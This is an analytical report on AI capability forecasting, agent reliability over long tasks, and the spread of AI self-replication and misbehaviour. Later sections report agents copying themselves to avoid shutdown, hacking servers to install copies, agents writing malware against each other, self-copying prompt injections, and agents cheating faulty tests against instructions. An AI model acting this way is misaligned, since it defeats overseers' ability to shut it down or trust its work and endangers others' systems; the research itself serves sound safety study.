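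This account also predicts that the rarity of the facts a model can learn increases slightly faster than the model's size, so a model ten times as large should learn facts somewhat more than ten times as rare. If dangerous knowledge followed the same rule, developers could use its frequency in the training data to estimate how large a model would have to be to learn it. Gu and colleagues tested the rule on invented biographies and simple reasoning tasks, not on anything close to designing a weapon.

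Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, whose argument Berti and colleagues adopt, think that no graph of test scores, smooth or jagged, could settle whether an ability is emergent. They want to see a mechanism inside the model that explains the new behaviour. That standard is hard to meet at present. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that methods for explaining what happens inside models have lagged behind what the models can do.

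### The same model trained two hundred times

Most graphs of ability against size show one model at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, suspected that this was part of the problem. A training run depends on a random seed, a number that fixes the model's starting values and the order of its training data. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small models at each of several sizes, changing only the seed.

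The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add numbers of 40 digits. A model can do this only if it has learned a general method. At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with some models getting most of the longer sums right and others almost none. The probability of a model landing in the successful cluster rose gradually with its size.

A simplified example shows how a gradual rise in the chance of success can produce a jump in scores. Suppose that a successful training run scores 90% and a failed one scores zero, and that the chance of success at five successive model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score over many runs then rises in a straight line, from 9% to 27%, 45%, 63% and 81%. But a researcher who trains one model at each size might well get 0, 0, 90, 90 and 90, and report that the ability emerged at the third size. A colleague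 with different seeds might get 0, 90, 0, 90 and 90. Zhao and colleagues found that, on a counting task, one seed gave a sharp jump and another a nearly straight line.

They then checked whether strict marking had created the clusters. For each model, they recorded the highest loss on any token in the correct answer, a measure that changes smoothly as the model's predictions change. The two clusters remained, so strict marking had not created them. In each run, the model either learned the method or failed to, and the chance of learning it changed smoothly with size.

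The experiments also showed a sharper underlying threshold, a minimum size below which no model learned the general method. The models were transformers, the standard design for language models, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which control how much each token draws on earlier tokens. The minimum was three layers or, when the researchers varied the width instead, two heads per layer. A cluster of successful runs appeared abruptly at that size, but most runs still failed, so a graph based on one run per size would usually have put the threshold too high.

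Training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then retrained the model on a mixture of news articles and MMLU questions. They varied the share of MMLU questions and repeated the process 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the smaller model scored near zero because they didn't give a valid multiple-choice answer. At 10%, the copies split into two clusters, one near zero and one at 25% or above, which is the score for guessing among four options. Above 20%, all of them scored at about the guessing level or better. The larger model had already reached that level at 10%.

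The split also appeared in the loss on MMLU, and was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). But the loss on the training text formed a single smooth cluster, so a developer could not have used it to predict which copies would succeed. The clusters differed mainly in whether a copy had learned to answer with one of the options, so the results reflect answer format more than knowledge. The copies also shared most of their earlier training, so they were not fully independent.

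For safety testing, this means a small model's failure is weaker evidence than it looks. If 10% of training runs at some size produce a dangerous ability, a single run will lack it nine times in ten, and ten runs will all lack it about a third of the time. Testing many small runs would give earlier warning than testing one. At the largest sizes, developers can't afford enough runs to measure the chance directly. Nobody has shown that models with hundreds of billions of parameters split into clusters like these.

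### Finding the right place to look

Zhao and colleagues compared models at the end of training, whereas Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models during training in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used five sizes of Pythia, a family of public models whose developers saved copies, or checkpoints, throughout training. The sizes ranged from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each.

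One task was to complete a repeated string of digits. In each run that learned it, the probability of the right digit stayed very low for a long time and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain the jump, because the measure is a probability. For most of training, checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart out of 143,000, so the rise took less than 1% of the run, though it may well have been smooth within that interval.

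The jump came at a different point for each seed. Larger models tended to learn the task earlier. All ten runs learned it at each of the two largest sizes, while some of the smaller models never did. Baherwani and colleagues think this explains Zhao's clusters. If models learn an ability at a random point and training stops at a fixed step, some runs will stop before the model has learned it. This will happen less often with larger models because they learn faster.

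They traced the jumps to changes in attention. To repeat a string of digits, for instance, a model has to look back at what followed the current digit the last time it appeared. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text. Afterwards, some of them focused on the previous token and others on the token to copy.

To test whether this change had caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues took the first checkpoint that could do the task and the one just before it. They ran a prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded each head's attention pattern. Then they ran the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint, forced one head at a time to use its recorded pattern, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. When they imposed the recorded patterns on the 16 heads with the largest effects all at once, the earlier checkpoint could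 do most of what the later one could, with no further training. The same procedure worked for three other tasks, including working out which of two people in a sentence receives something.

The earlier checkpoint therefore already had nearly everything it needed except the right attention patterns. This makes the ability harder to anticipate in a way that Schaeffer and colleagues' examples didn't show, because a model can be one small change away from an ability while scoring close to zero on a continuous measure of it. Patching doesn't provide a warning either, because the researchers had to take the attention patterns from a checkpoint that already had the ability.

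To study why the patterns are so hard to find, Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial puzzles where they knew which parts of the text mattered. Making the text longer could turn an easy puzzle into one on which no model made progress in 10,000 training steps, even though the rule stayed the same. When they nudged the attention heads towards those parts, the models began to learn almost at once. They suspect that each head searches separately, which would explain why models with more heads usually find the pattern sooner. They note that they studied only elementary tasks and language models with fewer than a billion parameters, and that larger models and more sophisticated abilities might behave differently.

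Researchers can get advance warning of a sudden ability when they know which internal part has to form first. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds and watched for an attention head that attends to the previous token, a known building block of the ability to continue a repeated sequence. The head appeared about 975 steps before the ability did, or roughly 15% of the training run. Howe used 15 of the runs to measure how much this gap varies, then predicted when each of the other 15 would acquire the ability. All 15 predictions were correct to within 150 steps. The best signal based on training loss came only about 50 steps before the ability, when the jump was almost under way.

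Howe then tried to break this method. In an artificial language where attending to the previous token was useful for another reason, the head formed even in models that could not acquire the ability, and the method gave a false alarm in all ten. Requiring both the head and a slight improvement in copying removed the false alarms. Researchers can build this kind of alarm only for an ability they have already thought of and whose mechanism they know, and so far they have worked out the mechanisms of only a few simple abilities.

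### Tasks that need a minimum number of layers

The strongest case for a true threshold in model size comes from tasks that a shallow model can't do no matter how long it trains. Suppose Alice lives in Switzerland, Bob lives with Alice, and Charlie lives with Bob. To find where Charlie lives, a model has to take three steps, from Charlie to Bob, from Bob to Alice, and from Alice to Switzerland.

Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, proves that a chain of D steps needs at least

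log₃(2D)

layers, under a simplified model of attention. A token can draw only on tokens with which it already shares some information, such as a name. Each layer lets it join up what those tokens have gathered, and this can at most triple the length of chain it knows about. Two layers can therefore follow no more than 4 steps, three layers no more than 13, and four layers no more than 40.

Muşat regards this as a very strong argument against the idea that emergent abilities are a mirage. It does prove that some abilities require a minimum number of layers, since a two-layer model can't follow a five-step chain however its answers are scored. It is less convincing as an explanation of the jumps in large models. On this bound, seven layers would be enough for a chain of 1,000 steps, and large language models have dozens. The minimum also depends on the length of the chain, so the longest chain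 models can follow grows gradually as they get deeper. And having enough layers doesn't guarantee success. When Muşat trained models of one to eight layers to give only the last item of a three-step chain, none learned to do it. Models that also had to give the items in between did learn, one step at a time.

Other tasks need more layers as the input gets longer. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), under standard assumptions about computation, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can tell whether two points are connected in networks of every size. A transformer can do it if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length, so the number required again rises slowly.

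All of these limits apply to a single pass through the layers. A model that writes out its reasoning makes a new pass for each token and can build on what it has already written. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested small transformers on a puzzle about rearranging five objects. The model reads a list of moves and must give the final arrangement out of 60 possibilities. Models that had to answer immediately solved short lists but failed on long ones, and models with more layers could solve longer lists. Models that wrote down the arrangement after every move solved lists of every length tested, up to 128 moves. When the researchers erased this working before the model gave its answer, accuracy dropped to chance.

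This result also appears beyond toy models. When He and colleagues erased the written reasoning of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the models' scores on two sets of competition mathematics problems fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. A developer who tested a model only on immediate answers could find a provable limit that would disappear as soon as a user let the model write out its reasoning.

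### From model size to the calendar

Governments and the public see a series of releases. The GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so the last was 26 times as large as the one before. An ability that grew steadily with size could still have gone from useless to useful between those two models. If a company releases models that far apart in size, its customers will see a sudden jump in ability because of the release schedule.

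A model can also gain an ability suddenly without being changed, when someone finds a better way to prompt it. Wei and colleagues found that asking a model to reason step by step improved its answers to mathematical word problems, but only at around 100 billion parameters and above. Models of that size already had this ability before anyone thought to ask for step-by-step reasoning. Tests before release can therefore miss abilities that a better prompt later brings out, and someone outside the developer may find that prompt.

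The reverse also happens, and a sharp threshold in size can look gradual across the industry. Sun and Wang, whose work Berti and colleagues review, analysed thousands of models on a public leaderboard and found no sharp jump on any of twelve tests. This is good evidence that models as a whole improve gradually, but it doesn't show that each family does. Families can jump at different sizes, as GPT-3 and LaMDA did at arithmetic, and pooling them spreads the jumps out.

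Researchers can use small models to forecast some of a large model's results. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes DataDecide, a project that tested whether small models could show which training data would suit a large one. With continuous measures, its forecasts for five common tests were over 80% accurate using 0.01% of the large model's computing power. But *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that forecasts of particular abilities have generally been much noisier than forecasts of loss. Choosing between datasets is also easier than predicting whether a model will gain a new ability.

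How much time a warning gives depends on when someone checks for it. If the largest training runs grew tenfold every two years, a small model trained with 0.01% of the computing power would be eight years behind the frontier. But a company that trains its small models a month before the large one gets only a month's notice from them. In a 100-day training run, an alarm like Howe's would go off about 15 days before the ability appeared, if it worked at that scale. That could be enough time to stop the run if someone was checking for that ability during training.

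## How errors add up when agents work on long tasks

An AI agent is a language model that takes a series of actions, such as running code or editing files, without a person directing each step. People often describe agents that work alone for days as different in kind from chatbots that answer one question. A chatbot can make an occasional mistake and still be useful, because its user reads the answer and can ask again. An agent working for days takes thousands of steps that nobody checks, so even a small chance of failure at each step can ruin the result.

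### A constant chance of failure

Suppose an agent fails at each step with probability f, the steps are independent, and one failure ruins the task. Its chance of completing N steps is

S = (1 − f)^N,

which is the formula for exact-match scoring with steps in place of tokens. Taking logarithms gives the length of task that it completes with probability S:

N = ln S / ln(1 − f)

An agent that fails at 1% of steps completes half of all 69-step tasks, and one that fails at 0.1% completes half of all 693-step tasks. When the failure rate per step, f, is small, an agent completes half of all tasks that are about 0.69/f steps long, so halving the failure rate doubles that length.

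| Required success rate | Steps at f = 1% | Steps at f = 0.1% | Steps at f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69 | 693 | 6,931 |
| 80% | 22 | 223 | 2,231 |
| 90% | 10 | 105 | 1,054 |
| 99% | 1 | 10 | 100 |

The task length for 99% success is always about 1/69 of the length for 50% success, because ln 0.5/ln 0.99 is about 69 and f cancels out. If each step would take a person five minutes, the agent in the middle column completes half the tasks that take people 58 hours, but it is 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 50 minutes. A software company whose engineers test everything before using it might call this agent autonomous, but it would be useless to a bank that wanted it to process payments overnight without checks.

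Progress on a task of fixed length can look like a jump. On a 1,000-step task, an agent with a 1% failure rate per step succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. Success rises to 14% when the failure rate falls to 0.2%, 37% at 0.1%, 61% at 0.05% and 90% at 0.01%. The rise is steep but continuous, and no particular failure rate separates agents that can do long tasks from agents that can't.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that tests of short tasks hide progress on long ones, since a gain from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step looks trivial but makes the achievable task ten times longer. To test only how well models carry out a plan, the researchers gave them the plan and the facts they needed. At each turn, a model had to look up the numbers assigned to some words and add them to a running total. Larger models did this correctly for many more turns than smaller ones, even when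 the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn.

The same experiments undermined the assumption that steps are independent, because accuracy per step fell as the task went on. Long inputs explained only part of the decline. A model also made more mistakes when the researchers put wrong answers into the record of its earlier turns. Using larger models did not fix this, but letting models reason before answering largely did.

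### Half-lives and time horizons

METR tests agents on software tasks that it has also given to skilled people. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours.

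*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) compares an AI agent to a radioactive atom, with a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task, it would then have a 25% chance of completing one twice as long. Ord found that a constant failure rate fit METR's results about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter. It also implies that an agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. That ratio is about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

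Horizons were doubling every seven months at the time, so Ord calculated that agents' 99% horizon would reach a given length about four years after their 50% horizon did. He also thought the constant failure rate, if real, suggested that agents were poor at recovering from their mistakes. People's success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would imply 6% success at 12 hours, but they still completed more than 20% of tasks of that length. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier errors, or that the data might mix people of different abilities.

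The newest figures are far higher. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of these tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, the four-year delay would shrink to under two years. If 40 hours is the 50% horizon, a constant failure rate would put the 99% horizon at 35 minutes.

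Such long horizons are hard to measure. Earlier in 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the task set used at the time. When METR (2026) introduced that set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more. A March analysis by METR (2026) shows how much the choice of curve matters. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of little more than one hour. When METR recalculated as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, even though this performance was strictly better, because the curve no longer had to fit a few failures on easy tasks.

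The rate of improvement is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every treatment of the human times, while an error as large as the typical difference between people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The horizons also depend on the kind of work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's reports on their own internal work. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' figures. He attributes the gap to real work being messier than METR's tasks.

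### Whether the failure rate changes during a task

Ord has since abandoned the constant rate. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credited Gus Hamilton with the evidence that changed his mind. Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve,

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k),

where s sets the overall timescale. If k is one, the failure rate is constant. If k is below one, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k below one for every AI model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

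At k = 0.6, an agent does better on tasks longer than its 50% horizon than it would with a constant failure rate. On tasks four times as long as the horizon, it succeeds 20% of the time instead of 6%. But very high reliability becomes much harder to reach. The 99% horizon is about 1,160 times shorter than the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 40-hour 50% horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about two minutes. METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that these horizons are "deeply uncertain".

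A falling curve of this kind can arise even if the failure rate never falls during any task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success per hour, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. The agent then completes 60% of one-hour tasks, 45% of two-hour tasks and 38% of three-hour tasks. The second hour seems to carry a 25% risk of failure and the third only 16%. The risk within each task is constant, but the longer tasks that the agent completes are more likely to be easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in 2025, and Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a value of k below one in Hamilton's fit is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises during each task.

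Running an agent several times on each task shows how much tasks differ. Using METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no evidence that failure rates fall during a task, and some evidence that they rise for the five strongest models in METR's older data. This analysis assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as easy as a one-hour task.

Zhao tested that assumption with a chain of small sums in which each answer feeds into the next. Zhao ran Qwen3-8B, an open model, on the same chains at 24 steps and at 48. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the task stopped there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued, though those steps were identical. In a second set of trials, the failure rate over steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued for 24 more steps. Most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.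 The effect was even larger for gpt-oss-20b when its chains grew from 48 to 96 steps.

These were small models doing sums, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents writing software. But the experiment shows why human working time is an imperfect substitute for a count of steps. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) provides another reason, which is that in METR's data, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take people two minutes.

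The chance of success changes smoothly with task length and with the quality of the agent, whether the failure rate rises or falls during a task, and none of this evidence shows a sudden jump. An agent that works for a week differs from a chatbot in degree of reliability, at least if neither can correct its errors.

### Von Neumann's majority vote

Error correction can introduce a true threshold. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1952) considered how a machine made of unreliable parts could remain reliable. The simplest job for such a machine is to remember a single bit, a 0 or a 1.

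Suppose the machine carries many copies of the bit on separate lines, and each line is wrong with probability p. A gate reads three lines and outputs whichever value at least two of them hold. If the errors are independent, exactly two lines are wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p) and all three with probability p³, so the majority is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. At p = 10% this is 2.8%, so the vote removes most of the errors.

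The gate is also unreliable, and with probability e it outputs the opposite of what it should. Its output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, or if the majority is right and the gate fails:

p' = (1 − e)(3p² − 2p³) + e(1 − 3p² + 2p³)
= e + (1 − 2e)(3p² − 2p³)

Many such gates working side by side produce a new set of lines for the next round of voting. If half the lines are wrong, the machine has forgotten the bit, and the formula keeps p at one half from then on. To find out whether the machine drifts towards that state, let m = 1 − 2p be the margin by which right lines outnumber wrong ones, as a share of all lines. Substituting m into the formula gives

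m' = (1 − 2e)(3m − m³)/2.

When m is small, m³ is negligible, and each round multiplies the margin by a gain of 1.5(1 − 2e). The gain is above one when e is below one in six, and a small margin then grows until the m³ term stops it. If e is one in six or more, even a machine that starts with every line right gradually loses its whole margin.

| Chance that a gate fails (e) | Gain for a small margin | Share of lines wrong in the long run |
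|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.47 | 1.03% |
| 5% | 1.35 | 5.9% |
| 10% | 1.20 | 15% |
| 15% | 1.05 | 31% |
| 16% | 1.02 | 38% |
| 20% | 0.90 | 50% |

The share of wrong lines rises smoothly to 50%, but the outcome differs in kind on the two sides of the threshold. With e at 10%, about one line in seven is wrong at any moment, yet anyone can recover the bit by taking the value that most lines hold. Adding lines makes it less likely that half will be wrong at once, so an engineer can make the memory last as long as needed. With e at 20%, the bit is lost no matter how many lines the machine has.

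The threshold depends on the design of the gate. For gates that read five lines, the same calculation gives about 23%. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, proved the exact noise threshold for gates with an odd number of inputs when the machine must be able to compute any logical function, which is harder than remembering a bit.

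### Agents that check their work

Checking doesn't always create a threshold. If an agent catches and repairs 90% of its mistakes as it makes them, and any mistake it misses ruins the task, its failure rate falls to a tenth and it can do tasks ten times as long, but it is still on the smooth curve. Von Neumann's machine is different because each round of voting can remove errors that earlier rounds missed.

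The closest experiment with language models is *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). Its system, MAKER, solved a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER gave each move to separate agents, which voted until one answer led by a set number of votes.

The arithmetic explains why this can work. Suppose each vote is right with probability 0.99, votes are independent and all wrong votes agree with one another. The chance that the wrong answer is the first to get k votes ahead is

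1/(1 + 99^k).

With a lead of three votes, the chance of an error at each step is about one in 970,000, so a million-step task would contain roughly one error. With a lead of four, the chance of any error in the whole task is only about 1%. A single agent with the same accuracy would complete half of all 69-step tasks and almost no million-step tasks. Longer tasks therefore need very little extra voting, as long as each vote is more likely to be right than wrong. Below 50% accuracy, voting makes the wrong answer more likely to win, so 50% is also a true threshold.

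MAKER had advantages that most agents lack. Ordinary software counted the votes, so the equivalent of von Neumann's e was almost zero. The puzzle also splits into tiny steps, each with one right answer, so the agents' answers can be compared. Debugging a large program or deciding which experiment to run seldom splits up this way. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), which applies the theory of error-correcting codes to groups of agents, describes MAKER as close in structure to the systems it analyses. The paper excludes general debate between language models, because their messages can be persuasive and are sometimes confidently wrong.

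Zhao's experiment also included a simple form of correction, in which Qwen3-8B started a new task at step 25 with the true value from step 24. Its error rate over the second half fell to about the level of a short task. But the researcher supplied that value. An agent working alone would have had to check its own midpoint value, and a mistake there would have made everything after it wrong. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* suggests a further danger, since errors left in the record made new ones more likely.

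Independence is the assumption that agents are least likely to satisfy, because copies of a model share the same training and tend to fail on the same problems. METR reports that on tasks taking people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Taking a majority vote over many attempts would not help with the third on which every attempt failed. Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were unanimous, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent.

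Correlation lowers von Neumann's threshold as well. Suppose that in a fraction c of votes the three inputs are effectively copies of one another, all right or all wrong together. Voting gains nothing in those cases, so the gain for a small margin falls to

(1 − 2e)(1.5 − 0.5c).

When c is one half, the gate can fail at most 10% of the time and still preserve the bit, down from 17%. When c is 0.8, the limit is under 5%, and when the inputs always agree, no imperfect gate can preserve the bit. Five voters that act as copies half the time have a limit of about 15%, still below the 17% limit for three independent voters. A developer who wants agents to check one another may therefore gain more from a checker that makes different mistakes, such as another company's model or a program that tests the result, than from more copies of the same model.

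## AI copies and bad behaviour that spread from agent to agent

One misbehaving AI agent can become many if it copies itself onto other computers or if other agents imitate it. The reproduction number used for epidemics, which is the average number of new cases each case causes, applies to both almost unchanged, and the threshold for sustained spread is still one. But most public debate about copying has been about whether an AI can copy itself at all.

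### Claims that AI has crossed a red line

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, reported that agents running on two freely available models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, could already copy themselves, though neither model was among the most capable of its day. They added that the agents could use this ability to avoid being shut down and to create a chain of replicas, and warned of "an uncontrolled population of AIs". *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) says it tested the whole task from start to finish, whereas earlier evaluations had tested the component skills. *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) reports that in one study by Pan's group at Fudan University in Shanghai, 11 of 32 models copied themselves when given prompts such as an instruction to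 avoid being killed.

The UK AI Security Institute was more cautious, concluding that the models it tested did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. *RepliBench*, by Black, Stickland and colleagues, divided self-replication into four parts: getting resources, obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), setting up a copy on another computer, and keeping it running for a long time. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 families of tasks. Models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

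These conclusions are compatible, because the Fudan agents already had access to the machine they copied themselves onto. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Palisade Research in which models started without that access. Each model had to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy an AI onto it and get the copy working. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%, excluding the runs in which it refused. Claude has no access to its own weights, so it installed one of Alibaba's Qwen models, while the Qwen models copied themselves. In one run, a Qwen model spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first prompt.

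Air and colleagues made this easy. Each server had one simple weakness and no defences, and the prompt told the model where to find it. The model also had instructions to spread. They note that the AI Security Institute measured a rise in replication ability from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025 but saw no model try to replicate spontaneously. But agents have written other self-copying software without such instructions. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* describes a test in which several agents, unaware of one another, had to translate the same program into different programming languages. When they noticed conflicting activity, they wrote self-replicating malware within four hours to attack the other agents.

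### From one copy to an outbreak

An AI that can copy itself may still be far from spreading widely. Suppose each copy tries to spread to five other machines before somebody removes it, and each attempt has a 15% chance of success. Each copy then makes an average of 5 × 0.15 = 0.75 new copies. Because this is below the critical point of 1, the spread eventually dies out, after an average total of 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 copies, including the original.

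If each copy gets five attempts to spread, the threshold is a success rate of 20%, at which each copy makes one new copy on average. If the success rate rises to 25%, each copy makes an average of 1.25 new ones. An outbreak that starts with one copy then has about a 45% chance of never dying out, if the attempts are independent and targets never run out. The threshold would be different if copies got more or fewer attempts.

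| Success rate per attempt | Attempts before removal | Reproduction number | Average outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 5 | 0.3 | 1.4 copies |
| 15% | 5 | 0.75 | 4 copies |
| 25% | 5 | 1.25 | possibly unlimited |
| 81% | 1 | 0.81 | 5.3 copies |
| 6% | 20 | 1.2 | possibly unlimited |

The last two rows use the success rates of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4. The weaker model is above the critical point and the stronger one is below it, because defenders remove the stronger one sooner. Testing whether a model can copy itself, or even how often it succeeds, is therefore not enough to determine whether it is above the critical point.

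The Palisade experiments gave each copy only one target, so they measured the first column but not the second. The largest Qwen model succeeded in 19% of attempts at the first step of a chain, 9% at the second and 6% at the third, where it faced different weaknesses. At 6%, a copy would need at least 17 attempts to produce more than one new copy on average. If refusals count as failures, the success rate at the third step was 1.4%, and a copy would need more than 70 attempts.

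Seventy attempts may not be many for an undetected program. Copying took 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. Ten days is enough for 240 hour-long attempts, which would give a reproduction number of 2.4 at a 1% success rate. But a copy would also need 240 machines to try, each reachable, vulnerable and equipped with enough graphics processors to run the model. Air and colleagues think that finding such machines is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. They didn't test how many an AI could find, so we don't know the reproduction number for any of these models in the real world.

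Smaller models would have more devices to copy themselves onto. In October 2026 Anthropic warned that small models might be able to copy themselves onto household devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes within months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). The company expected the models to spread slowly, which would give defenders longer to respond.

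Some agents may not need to copy a model to reproduce. *Personality self-replicators* points out that an agent of the OpenClaw type consists of a few text files plus a framework that calls a language model, so it can reproduce by copying the files. This is much easier than moving a model's weights, but the copies depend on outside resources. If they all used one company's model, for instance, that company might be able to cut them all off.

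An AI could also rent computers instead of breaking into them. METR has analysed "rogue replication", in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. For agents that rent their computers to multiply, each must earn enough before it is shut down to cover its own costs and pay for more than one new copy. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR thought it would probably be impractical for the authorities to shut down hidden clusters of such agents. METR nevertheless gave low priority to a specific test threshold for rogue replication and concentrated on broader abilities, such as adapting to new circumstances. That seems sensible, since an agent that can't adapt probably won't last long enough to replace itself. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes a similar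 view from a 2025 paper, that an AI's autonomy, persistence, goals and network access matter far more than whether it can copy itself.

### How defenders lower the number

Defenders can stop the spread without catching every copy. At a reproduction number of 1.25, they need to cut new copies by just over a fifth. Finding each copy after it has made three attempts to spread, instead of five, lowers the number to 0.75. Repairing a third of the vulnerable machines lowers it to 0.83 and works like immunising a third of a town. Weaker measures can be enough together because their effects multiply. Allowing four attempts instead of five and reducing the success rate from 25% to 22.5% gives 0.9, although neither change would be enough alone.

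Refusals help too, at least for now. Counting them as failures cuts the largest Qwen model's success rate at the first step from 19% to 7%. But the refusals were inconsistent, and anyone with an open model can remove its safety training.

Malicious instructions can spread similarly when an agent reads them and passes them on to others. *AgentWorm* (2026) models such an attack, assuming that each agent has five contacts and that owners clean up 5% of infected agents per cycle, and calculates a reproduction number between 21 and 32. If owners clean up half of the infected agents per cycle, the same formula gives about 1.6 to 2.4, so a second measure of moderate strength could bring the number below one. These figures are calculated from assumed contacts, not measured in an outbreak. In larger simulations, *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found that such an attack could reach 60–80% of a group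 of personal assistants. OpenAI has disclosed self-copying instructions among its own simulated agents, but *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that the company saw no effect outside the simulation.

### Cheating that spreads through a team

Bad behaviour can also spread without an attacker or any copying of software. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents (counting an agent again for each round it worked), using six commercial models. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They could submit correct code anyway, report the faulty test, or cheat, against their instructions, by writing code to produce the wrong answer the test expected.

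Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, they could read a shared record of their teammates' code, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if not. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid also planted cheats in the record to test their effect. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

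Many agents still cheated after seeing that an earlier cheat had been rejected. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw these cheats in the record also cheated. This may be partly because a rejected cheat still shows the next agent how to pass the test.

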